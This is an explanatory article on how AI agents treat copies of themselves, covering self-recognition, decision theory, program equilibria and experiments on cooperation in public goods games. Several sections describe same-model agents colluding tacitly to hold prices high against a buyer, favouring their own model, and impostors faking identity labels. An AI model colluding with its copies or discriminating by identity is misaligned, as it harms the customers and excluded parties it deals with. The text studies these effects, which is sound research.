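# AI agents that treat copies of themselves differently: effects on cooperation, collusion and favouritism

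## What it means for an AI agent to treat its copies differently

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through software, such as searching, sending messages and placing orders. Agents that work for different people increasingly deal with one another. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that both sides of a deal often run on the same model family, because users tend to pick from the same few capable models. So researchers have begun to ask whether an agent acts differently when it thinks the other agent is a copy of itself.

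For example, a bakery chain's buying agent might ask two mills for a price on flour, with each mill answering through its own selling agent. The buying agent and the first mill's agent run on the same model, such as a version of Alibaba's Qwen, while the second mill's agent runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models. Both mills quote the same price for the same flour. If the buying agent regularly picks the first mill, but would stop doing so if it couldn't tell which models the mills used, it is treating its copy differently. Bargaining harder with the first mill because of the shared model would also count. Either can happen without anyone at the bakery asking for it. The two agents also have different goals despite sharing a model, because the first mill's agent is instructed to get as much for the flour as it can.

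A *copy* of an agent is another running instance of the same model. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a fresh run with its own randomness and its own context (the text the model has before it). Copies in this loose sense can have different users, instructions and goals. An exact copy, as Kundu and colleagues note, would need the same base model, the same rounding of the model's internal numbers, the same surrounding software and the same prompt, and an agent will rarely meet one. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses the strict sense. It describes to a model a second deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asks whether that deployment is the model itself. The bakery's agent and the mill's agent are far from exact copies, so an argument that holds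 for exact copies may not apply to them.

A *model family* is the set of models that one developer sells under one name, such as GPT, Claude or Qwen. Members of a family can differ considerably in size and age, so they are not copies of each other. Whether two models behave alike is a separate question from whether they are copies or belong to the same family. Models from different companies often behave alike, partly because their training data overlap, while two copies with opposite instructions may behave quite differently.

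Three more terms describe an agent's identity. The *true model* is the one that produces the agent's behaviour. The *visible label* is whatever agents learn from their surroundings about an agent's identity, and it may be true, false or arbitrary. *Self-identification* is a model's belief about which model it is. "Belief" here is shorthand for information, in the context or retained from training, that shapes what the agent does. To identify another agent as a copy, an agent usually needs beliefs about both the other's identity and its own, and either belief can be wrong.

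### How an agent comes to believe that it faces a copy

The simplest way for an agent to learn that it is dealing with a copy of itself is for somebody to tell it. The operator names the other party's model in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads first. Most experiments use this method. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told GPT-4o, among other models, that its opponent was GPT-4o. In their two-player games this was a lie, and a model would take the opponent for a copy only if it knew that it was itself GPT-4o.

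An agent can also learn which model another agent runs on from metadata. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that an agent's identity is a configuration detail that can reach other agents through agent names or message headers, although nobody means it to guide their behaviour. A selling agent named "qwen-sales-2" reveals its model in every message. Under Agent2Agent, a formal standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "agent card", which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes as a manifest with the agent's name, description, provider and version. Google Cloud lists no field for the underlying model, so the bakery's agent would learn the mill agent's model from the card only if somebody at the mill had written it into the name or description.

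An agent can also guess whether it is facing a copy from the way the other side writes, or by asking it questions. Mitropolsky and colleagues tested the second method by having a model talk to a partner that was equally likely to be a copy of itself or a different model told to imitate it. The model then had to say which kind of partner it had. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 77%, but GPT-5.4 only 55% and Mistral Large 45%. More turns helped the stronger questioners. When Gemini was imitating it, Claude Opus went from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. Mitropolsky and colleagues also describe a shortcut that doesn't require judging style. If every instance of a model has access to the same stored password, a copy can ask for it.

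Models do much worse when they can't ask questions. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, showed ten models short texts and a list of ten possible authors. The models named the right one about one time in ten, no better than guessing. With texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning tended to associate good writing with the families they ranked highest. Results were similar for computer code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked five models whether they had written a given program. The models scored between 49% and 58% on a measure that averages the success rates on their own code and on other models' code, so always answering "no" would score 50%. When the models had to pick their own program out of a pair, most tended to choose the longer one.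 As a result, models that write long programs appeared to recognise their own work, while those that write short programs appeared to mistake other models' work for their own.

The code still contains traces of authorship. After Barkhordar and Thapa stripped out comments and renamed variables, a simple classifier they had trained for the task could still tell most pairs of authors apart. So the weakness is in how a model without that training uses the evidence when it is simply asked about authorship. Most of the five models were small or fast, and the questioning test suggests that stronger ones can do better in conversation. But a buying agent that reads two short quotes and guesses at their authors will probably guess wrong.

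Models can also be wrong about what they are. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gave the name "self-identification confusion" to cases in which a model, asked directly what it is, claims to be another model. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) instead hid the question inside stories, puzzles and pictures. Of the sixteen models tested, MiniMax-M2.5 explicitly claimed to be another model in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. Qwen3.5-Plus did so in 74% of conversations, and its successor Qwen3.6-Plus in 14%. Krishna and Jain suspect the cause is distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another and may pick up the other model's claims about its identity along with its skills. They designed their prompts to induce mistakes and expect models to handle a plain question adequately, so these figures don't indicate everyday error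 rates.

Labels can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. A mill may change its AI supplier and keep the agent's old name, or choose a name it hopes will please buyers, and the effect on the bakery is the same. If the bakery's Qwen agent mistook itself for Claude and favoured its own copies, it would send orders to whichever mill advertised a Claude agent, even if another mill's agent really was a copy of it.

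### Discrimination, sameness, collusion and exclusion

*Identity discrimination* means that an agent treats another agent differently because of its believed or actual identity, while the other's conduct and offer stay the same. The natural test is to change only the other agent's label. If the bakery's buying agent then shifts its orders, it is discriminating. Favouring agents that share its own label or model is called *in-group favouritism*. An agent can also disfavour them, and Long and Teplica measured effects on cooperation in both directions. The test is harder when agents see no labels, because replacing the other agent's model also changes what that agent writes and offers.

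Agents can also behave identically without recognising each other as copies. Suppose both mills switch to the same GPT model and both quote 84 cents the next morning. Two runs of one model with the same costs and instructions will tend to arrive at the same figure, so hiding every label that identifies the agents would not change the quotes.

*Tacit collusion* means prices above the competitive level without any communication or agreement, so whether the 84 cents counts depends on whether it is above that level. Matching quotes do not prove it, because mills with equal costs would also charge equal prices under strong competition. Recognising a copy might make high prices easier to sustain, which is one reason to study how agents treat their copies. But agents built on different models can also collude tacitly, since each can learn that cutting its price only leads the other to cut too.

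*Exclusion* occurs when an agent or firm loses trade, information or influence because of its identity rather than its offer. The second mill is excluded, for example, if the bakery never buys from it even when both mills charge the same price. Much discrimination does not go this far. A buying agent might haggle longer with one mill than with the other and still split its orders evenly. A single buyer's bias harms the second mill very little if the other buyers run on a mixture of models, but a great deal if nearly all of them run on Qwen.

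Some writers, including Long and Teplica, call such discrimination "unconscious", in quotation marks. The word means only that the agent does not mention the cause in its stated reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. It does not imply an inner life. Stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to what influenced a decision, so a buying agent that writes only about price and delivery may still have responded to the name in the header.

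### Two games that measure cooperation

Many of the experiments replace flour with points and use one of two games from economics. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. In Kundu and colleagues' version, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the table, the first number in each cell is player A's payoff.

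| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting whatever B does, so defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A player that switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player that switches alone rises from 2 to 3.

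"Cooperate" is a technical term here and doesn't imply approval. If the players are the two mills, and each chooses between holding the price at 84 cents and undercutting the other, they cooperate by holding the price, and the bakery pays more.

The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to larger groups and to choices of degree. Each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a multiplier, and the players share it equally, whatever each of them put in. In the two-player version of Long and Teplica each player receives 10 points a round and the multiplier is 1.6, so that a player who contributes C, when total contributions are T, earns

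payoff = (10 − C) + (1.6 × T) / 2

Suppose one player contributes 8 points and the other contributes 2. The pool of 10 points grows to 16, and each player receives 8. The first player kept 2 points, so it ends with 10, the same as if neither had contributed. The second kept 8, so it ends with 16, 6 more than the first.

Each point in the pool becomes 1.6 points, of which the contributor gets back 0.8. The contributor therefore loses 0.2 for each point it gives, however much the other player gives. The first player would have ended the round with 11.6 points instead of 10 if it had contributed nothing. The second player would also have gained by keeping its 2 points, ending with 16.4. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to contribute nothing, because neither can then do better by changing its contribution alone. Each would end with 10 points, whereas both would have 16 if they contributed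 everything. This conflict between individual and group gain appears whenever the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players, because the group then gains from each contributed point while the contributor loses. The conflict is stronger in a larger group because each contributor gets back less, only 0.4 of each point with four players and the same multiplier.

Long and Teplica let their models play 20 rounds and told them so in advance. On the standard argument, players who know the number of rounds contribute nothing, just as they would in a single round. Nobody contributes in round 20, because no later round remains in which anyone could reward a contribution. Since nothing that happens in round 19 can change that, nobody contributes in round 19 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument fails if the players do not know which round is the last, as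 John Nash pointed out in his comments on a draft by Flood, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A player can then cooperate until the other defects and defect forever after, and two players who both follow this rule are in equilibrium if they care enough about future rounds. Mills that quote a price every week with no end in sight are in this position, and could hold their price at 84 cents for years without either agent knowing what model the other runs on.

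All these arguments are about what a player gains by changing its own choice while the other player's choice stays the same. When both players are runs of one model, the other's choice may not stay the same, because whatever leads one run to keep its points may lead the other to do so too.

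## Theory: when a copy should be treated differently, and who gains

### The argument for cooperating with a copy

If the other player will probably choose as you do, the case for defecting is less obvious. Hofstadter (1985) described a test of this idea in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect. That one choice would be the friend's move in a one-round prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector who met a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

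Hofstadter thought his friends should all cooperate (C) rather than defect (D). He argued that if reasoning alone determines the choice, everyone must reach the same answer, just as two children in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So they will all choose C or all choose D, and they are better off with C. He called players who reason like this *superrational*. Most of his friends didn't reason this way, and five of the first seven replies he reported were D. Sidney Nagel, who defected with regret, explained that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

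Their disagreement is also one between two theories of rational choice. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act with the best expected result given that one performs it, so it counts whatever the act indicates about the other player. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act causes. If an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 is certain that its copy will choose as it does, then on the evidential view cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. A causal decision theorist holds the probability that the copy cooperates fixed while comparing the two acts, so defecting is still worth 1 point more, as it is against any player. This difference stays the same even if learning that the other player is a copy changes that probability.

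Philosophers have the same dispute about Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take the thousand dollars beside it. Taking both gets you a thousand more whatever is in the box, yet people who take only the closed box usually get the million. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prediction need not come before your choice, as long as your choice has no effect on it, and that the other player's move in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition.

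Leslie (1991) defended the evidential side with a thought experiment about a universe with two identical halves, in which your exact double does whatever you do. If you want a bird killed in the other half, you need only throw a stone at the matching bird in yours. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that it guarantees results as surely as real causing does. That may be right for exact doubles, but a causal decision theorist can reply that your stone still had no effect on the other half.

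The superrationality argument requires the players to face the same problem and reason about it in the same way, and a shared model guarantees neither. The players don't have to like each other or want the same thing. Each of Hofstadter's friends was supposed to want as much money as possible for himself or herself. The two mills' selling agents might qualify if both run on the same model, since each is trying to earn as much as it can for its own mill. But the bakery's buying agent and a mill's agent have different options, and it isn't clear what it would mean for them to make "the same" choice. So superrationality gives the mills' agents a reason to compete less hard with each other, but gives the bakery's agent hardly any reason to favour a mill that uses its model.

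### How similar is similar enough

Copies with different prompts will match each other only some of the time. Kundu and colleagues built a definition around this. It applies to symmetric games, in which every player has the same options and the same payoffs for the same choices. Suppose that all players follow a strategy s, and one of them considers switching to another strategy s′. It expects each other player to make the same switch with probability b and to stay with s otherwise. The players are in a *similarity equilibrium* if no such switch would raise the payoff of the player considering it. For two players, where u(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, the condition is

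u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s) for every alternative s′

When b = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, because the others don't change their actions when one player does. When b = 1, each player chooses the action that is best if everyone chooses it, which is Hofstadter's answer. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how language models may decide, and leave open whether deciding this way is rational. A causal decision theorist would reject this way of deciding for any b above zero.

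In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose first that both players defect and get 1 each. A player that switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other follows and 0 if it doesn't, so it expects

2 × b + 0 × (1 − b) = 2b

This is more than 1 when b is above 1/2. Now suppose that both cooperate and get 2 each. A player that switches to defecting gets 1 if the other follows and 3 if it doesn't, so it expects

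1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b

This is more than 2 when b is below 1/2. So the only similarity equilibrium is mutual cooperation when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection when b is below 1/2.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues calculate that it falls to 1/5 if the payoff is 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for lone defection, because there is more to gain from being followed. Some payoffs give no single threshold. With Hofstadter's dollars, a player in a defecting pair gains from adding a small chance of cooperating once b exceeds 1/4, but full cooperation is stable only when b is at least 2/3. Between those values, both players choose randomly between cooperating and defecting.

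The value b is the chance that the other player follows a switch, but it can easily be misread as the chance that the two choices match. Suppose an agent is told that the other player is "60% similar" and takes this to mean a 60% chance of the same choice and a 40% chance of the opposite one. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and defecting 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. On this reading, cooperation is the better choice only above 75%, so two agents with the same goal and the same number can reach different decisions if they interpret the number differently. Kundu and colleagues found both readings in the reasoning of language models. A record of past agreement doesn't establish b, because two agents that have always defected agree 100% of the time, yet their record doesn't show what either would do if the other cooperated.

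The public goods game works the same way, with more players to follow. When the multiplier is 1.6 and there are n players, each contributed point returns 1.6/n to every player. An agent that contributes a point expects b × (n − 1) of the others to contribute one with it, so contributing pays if

(1.6 / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × b) > 1

With two players, the condition is 0.8 × (1 + b) > 1, so b must be above 0.25. With four players, it is 0.4 × (1 + 3b) > 1, so b must be above 0.5.

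Cooperation is harder in larger groups because a contributor recovers less of its own point and depends more on the others. To break even, it needs 0.2 from the other player in a group of two, and 0.6 from the other three in a group of four. In the group of four, each point the others contribute is worth only 0.4 to it, so on average at least one and a half of the three must follow. The share of the other players who must follow keeps rising with group size, but only towards 0.625. A real agent may find large groups harder still if it worries that somebody won't follow, since that becomes more likely with every player added.

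Cooperation among copies can benefit outsiders. Suppose three of the four players are copies certain to make the same choice, and the fourth is an unrelated agent that contributes nothing. For each point a copy gives, it gets back 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, so each copy contributes all 10 of its points. The pool of 30 grows to 48, and every player receives 12. The copies end with 12 each instead of 10, and the outsider, which kept its 10, ends with 22.

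The result is different when cooperation means a high price. Kundu and colleagues include the *traveler's dilemma*, which they describe as two sellers each naming a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. On the standard analysis, the sellers undercut each other until both charge 2. But if both charge 5 and one cuts to 4, it earns 6 if the other stays at 5 and only 4 if the other follows. If it gives probability b to the other following, it expects 6 − 2b. Once b reaches 1/2, cutting the price is no better than the 5 it already earns. Above 2/3, the top price is the only similarity equilibrium. If the mills' agents reasoned like this, they would be colluding tacitly, and the bakery would pay the top price.

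### Recognition that needs no such reasoning

A causal decision theorist can also cooperate with a copy if the copy can check what it is dealing with. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a *program equilibrium* to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program reads the other's code before it moves. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing its program, so the pair is an equilibrium. The players don't have to treat their choices as evidence, because submitting a different program causes the other program to act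 differently.

CliqueBot is fragile, though. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. By that standard, two Qwen agents with different prompts would not count as copies. Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described programs that avoid this problem by looking for a mathematical proof about how the other program will act. Such a program can cooperate with others whose code differs from its own, and never cooperates with one that defects against it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a simpler version, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and cooperates if the simulated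 program does. The small chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Unlike CliqueBot, all these programs respond to what the other program will do, regardless of its identity.

An agent in a market will rarely see another agent's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each program sees only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two programs are. In the main example, each player submits a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. With both thresholds at 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player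 lowers its threshold to 0.8, its own program cooperates 60% of the time and the other player's 80%. The player who lowered the threshold sees its expected payoff fall from 3 to 2.8, because it loses more from the other program's defections than it gains from its own.

Agents may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. When Oesterheld and colleagues let pairs of randomly initialised simple neural networks learn best responses to each other, the networks generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only after the researchers had trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents. Duclaux and colleagues extended program equilibrium to agents that have only partial information about each other, such as that they belong to the same model family. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information allowed more cooperation, both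 in equilibrium and in a population where successful programs spread.

Much simpler agents can also favour their own kind. *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulated 100 agents, each with a tolerance and a *tag*, a number between 0 and 1 that the others could see. In every generation, each agent met three others at random and could give each of them 1 point by giving up 0.1 of its own. It gave if the gap between their tags was no larger than its tolerance. Agents with high scores had more offspring, which inherited their tag and tolerance with occasional mutations. The agents didn't remember earlier meetings or predict what the others would do. Even so, over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, they gave in 73.6% of meetings.

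Cooperation in this model took place mainly within one dominant group, whose members had nearly identical tags and did well because they kept meeting each other. The group typically grew to 75–80% of the population. Then a mutant would appear whose tag was close enough to receive gifts but whose tolerance was too low to give in return. Its descendants formed a new group, and the old one died out. The rate of giving also depended on the number of meetings, falling to 4.3% when agents had two per generation instead of three. The model has a built-in bias towards similar agents, because tolerance can't fall below zero and so agents with identical tags always give to each other. Axelrod and a co-author (2005) later found that without such a bias, tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation.

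A *secret handshake* is a signal that agents use to find their own kind in a hostile population. Robson (1989), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, considered a mutant that gives a signal and conditions its behaviour on whether the opponent gives it too. In a population that always defects, such mutants can cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. With the payoffs used here, they get 1 against the defectors, as everyone does, and 2 against each other, so they spread. But an impostor that gives the signal and then defects gets 3 from every honest signaller. Robson therefore found that cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma can last for a while but not permanently. Wiseman and Yilankaya, in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, found the same weakness when sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff. An agent can fake the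 name in a message header at no loss to itself, so impostors can exploit favouritism that relies on names in the same way.

### Who gains, and who pays

A 2004 competition recreated Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a player's move could sometimes come out wrong, and researchers could enter more than one program. The winning program came from a group at the University of Southampton. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain that they entered four teams of 28 programs each. Every program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a code word, and compared its opponent's opening moves with its own team's code words. Ordinary members cooperated with one another and defected against every program they didn't recognise. When they met their team's leader,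 they kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and them nothing. The winner was one of these leaders, and it scored 13% more than the best program from outside the group. University of Southampton (2004) announced that the group had found a way for agents to "recognise and collude with one another despite the noise".

Against everyone outside its team, the winning leader used tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Its winning margin came from its team-mates. In later simulations with one team and eighteen outside strategies, Rogers and colleagues varied the size of the team. When it grew from two programs to five, the leader's average score per round rose from 2.34 to 2.57, while the best outsider's fell from 2.35 to 2.22. All the other outsiders lost points as well. The ordinary members gave up some points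 for the leader, but in the team of five they still outscored every outsider, because they could keep cooperating with each other while accidental defections disrupted cooperation among the rest.

The team's designers planned all this, and they set the members to defect against outsiders for the whole game. Language models needn't go so far for their favouritism to matter. Suppose that agents in a large population meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Every agent recognises its own model without error, cooperates with it and defects against all others. If 80% of the agents run on model A and 20% on model B, the average payoffs are

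A: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8

B: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

Both kinds of agent follow the same rule and play equally well. The agents on model B earn a third less only because they meet agents on their own model less often. In general, an agent's average payoff is 1 plus its model's share of the population.

| Share of A and B | Average payoff, A | Average payoff, B | Encounters in which both cooperate |
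|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 80% and 20% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 68% |
| 95% and 5% | 1.95 | 1.05 | 90.5% |

The even split is the fairest and also the least cooperative. As one model takes over, cooperation becomes more common and the remaining minority does worse. Judged only by its overall rate of cooperation, the market would seem to improve even as it shut some agents out. Whether model B's users lose from recognition depends on what would happen without it. If all agents would otherwise defect and get 1, even the minority gains a little. If they would all cooperate and get 2, both groups lose, and the minority loses four times as much as the majority.

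A user of model B can avoid the lower payoff by switching to model A, but this raises A's share and lowers the payoff for those who stay with B. A small initial lead could therefore grow into a monoculture even if the two models are equally good. A user could also keep model B and label it as A. If agents identified copies by their labels, a single mislabelled B agent that defected against everyone would earn 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, more than any honest agent. If agents instead cooperated only with the other model, the payoffs would swap, with 1.2 for the majority and 1.8 for the minority.

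Theory can show that copies could cooperate without any agreement, how similar they would need to be, and who would lose under a given rule. It can't show which rule, if any, a language model follows. A model might reason like Hofstadter or like Nagel, or it might respond to a familiar name without reasoning about it. Kundu and colleagues found that models given the same similarity score act very differently from one another, so each model's behaviour has to be measured separately.

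## Experiments in which a model is told that it is playing against itself

The simplest way to test how a model treats its copies is to tell it that it is playing against one and see whether its choices change. Long and Teplica did this in their 20-round public goods game. They paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3.

Each pair played under two conditions. In the "no-name" condition, the models were told in the system prompt that they would play a game with "one other AI agent". In the "name" condition, that phrase was replaced with the model's own name. GPT-4o was told it would play with GPT-4o, and Sonnet 4 was told it would play with Claude Sonnet 4, although they were actually playing each other.

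The prompt could also set a goal. *Collective* agents were told to prioritise collective welfare and *selfish* agents their own payoff, while *neutral* agents received only the rules. Each pair of models played 100 games in each condition for each of the nine pairings of these agent types. After every round, each agent learned the total contributions and could work out what the other had given.

### How much the name changed contributions

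In Study 1, the name lowered GPT-4o's average contribution by 2.25 points a round when both agents were collective, and raised it by 2.98 points when both were selfish. The largest change in any pairing was 4.18 points, for a selfish Qwen3 playing a collective Llama 4. Long and Teplica concluded that, Llama 4 aside, models defect more under the name if they are collective and cooperate more if they are selfish. (One sentence in their results says that all four models gave less when both agents were selfish, but their own figures show all four giving more.)

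Changes of this size matter in a game with 10 points a round. When both agents were selfish, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 together put 6.2 more points into the pool each round under the name condition. By the payoff formula, GPT-4o gained about 2 points a round and Sonnet 4 about 1.7. When both were collective, GPT-4o cut its contribution much more than Sonnet 4 did. As a result, GPT-4o's payoff barely changed, while Sonnet 4 lost about 1.7 points a round.

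Study 2 repeated the experiment with prompts reworded by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also dropped two parts of Study 1, the agents' written reasoning before each contribution and the message in every round that repeated the rules and the opponent's identity. The table gives the change in average contribution per round in the name condition, for pairs of agents with the same goal.

| Model | Collective, Study 1 | Collective, Study 2 | Neutral, Study 1 | Neutral, Study 2 | Selfish, Study 1 | Selfish, Study 2 |
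|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

Long and Teplica describe the changes as conserved in Study 2, only less pronounced. That seems to overstate how well they held up. Across the nine pairings and four models, the average size of the change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and its direction reversed in 14 of 36 cases. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 now gave less in seven of the nine pairings, including most of those in which they were selfish. So the rule that selfish agents become more generous did not hold after the rewording, although many of the Study 2 changes are so small that their direction may be noise.

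Long and Teplica drew a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, around each model's average contribution in every round. They counted a difference as significant if the intervals for the two conditions didn't overlap. By this standard, five or six of the nine pairings showed an effect in Studies 1 and 2. The standard is strict for a single round, because two equally noisy averages would differ that much by chance less than 1% of the time. But a game has 20 rounds, which makes a chance difference in at least one of them more likely, and some effects were brief. In Study 2, Sonnet 4's contributions in the neutral pairing differed significantly only in the first three rounds. One test per pairing, on the average contribution over a whole game, would have been easier to interpret.

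Study 3 was the only one in which the models actually played against themselves. Four copies of one model, all with the same goal, played 50 games in each condition, and only the label differed between conditions. With four players, each player also lost more by contributing than in the two-player games.

With a collective goal, Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more per round when it read that the other players were Sonnet 4, whereas in the two-player studies it had given less under the name condition in five of six pairings. Llama 4 gave up to 1.5 points more with a collective goal, but significantly less with a selfish goal because it began to defect earlier. Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more with a selfish goal, and gave more for the first five rounds with a collective one. GPT-4o, which had reacted strongly in Study 1, showed no significant change with any goal. Long and Teplica count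 7 of the 12 comparisons as significant, though they describe at most six significant results individually.

### Possible explanations

Long and Teplica suspect that the name made models expect a capable opponent. In the name condition, models occasionally wrote that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities, and a collective agent might worry that such an opponent would defect. But a capable opponent could be a reason to cooperate or to defect, since it might see that contributing nothing is the equilibrium, or that both players earn more if both contribute everything. Their suggestion therefore can't explain why collective and selfish agents moved in opposite directions.

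Other evidence suggests that the name adds little to this expectation. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The more carefully a player expects the others to reason, the lower it should guess, down to 0. The prompt described the opponents as humans, as other AI models, or as "AI models like you". Significantly lower guesses against AI models than against humans came from 21 of the models. Their typical guess was 20 against humans, and 0 against both other AI models and models like themselves.

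So most of the change came from hearing that the opponents were AIs, which models in Long and Teplica's no-name condition had already been told. The comparison isn't perfect. Twelve of Kim's models typically guessed 0 against any AI and could go no lower, and on average 20 of the 21 did guess slightly lower against models like themselves. A guessing game also has no gains from cooperation. But if expecting a strong reasoner were the only cause, replacing "another AI agent" with a name should have had a small effect.

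Long and Teplica also considered whether the models had become suspicious. In Study 1, Sonnet 4's stated reasoning sometimes mentioned the repeated rules. In one game it included complaints about "the SEVENTH reminder" and an increasingly competitive framing. Long and Teplica counted 125 uses of "reminder" in 41 rounds and 53 uses of "human" in 35 rounds, all by Sonnet 4 in the name condition. These remarks were their main reason for running Study 2. The effects were smaller in that study, which removed the reminders.

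The reminders probably weren't the main cause, though. The remarks appear in well under 1% of the 18,000 rounds that Sonnet 4 played in the name condition. Qwen3 never made one, yet it had the largest changes of the four models. In Study 1, the contributions of every model except Llama 4 already differed by 2 to 3 points in the first round, before any reminder could have become annoying. Study 2 also changed the wording and removed the written reasoning, so it can't show which of the three changes made the effects smaller.

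The wording of the prompts may account for much more. In Study 1, the neutral prompts were identical in the two conditions except for the name, and when both agents received them, the name raised contributions by only 0.1 to 0.5 points. The other prompts differed in more than the name. As printed in the appendix, the selfish prompt for the name condition has a redundant sentence about playing "one other AI agent" where the selfish instruction should be. The main text quotes a version that includes the instruction.

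If the models received the version in the appendix, Study 1 compared agents instructed to maximise their own payoff with agents that had no such instruction, so it is unsurprising that the first group gave less. The results fit this reading fairly well. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 gave more in the name condition in all nine cases in which they were selfish, by between 1.2 and 4.2 points. In Study 2, where both prompts contain the instruction, the changes in those nine cases range from −0.9 to +0.5 points. The 2.98-point figure therefore shouldn't count as evidence about copies unless someone reproduces it with matching prompts.

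A missing instruction can't explain why collective agents gave less, since both versions of their prompt include the collective instruction. But their name prompt also has the redundant sentence. The prompt mentions a game with GPT-4o and then a game with "one other AI agent", so it might be unclear whether the model has one opponent or two.

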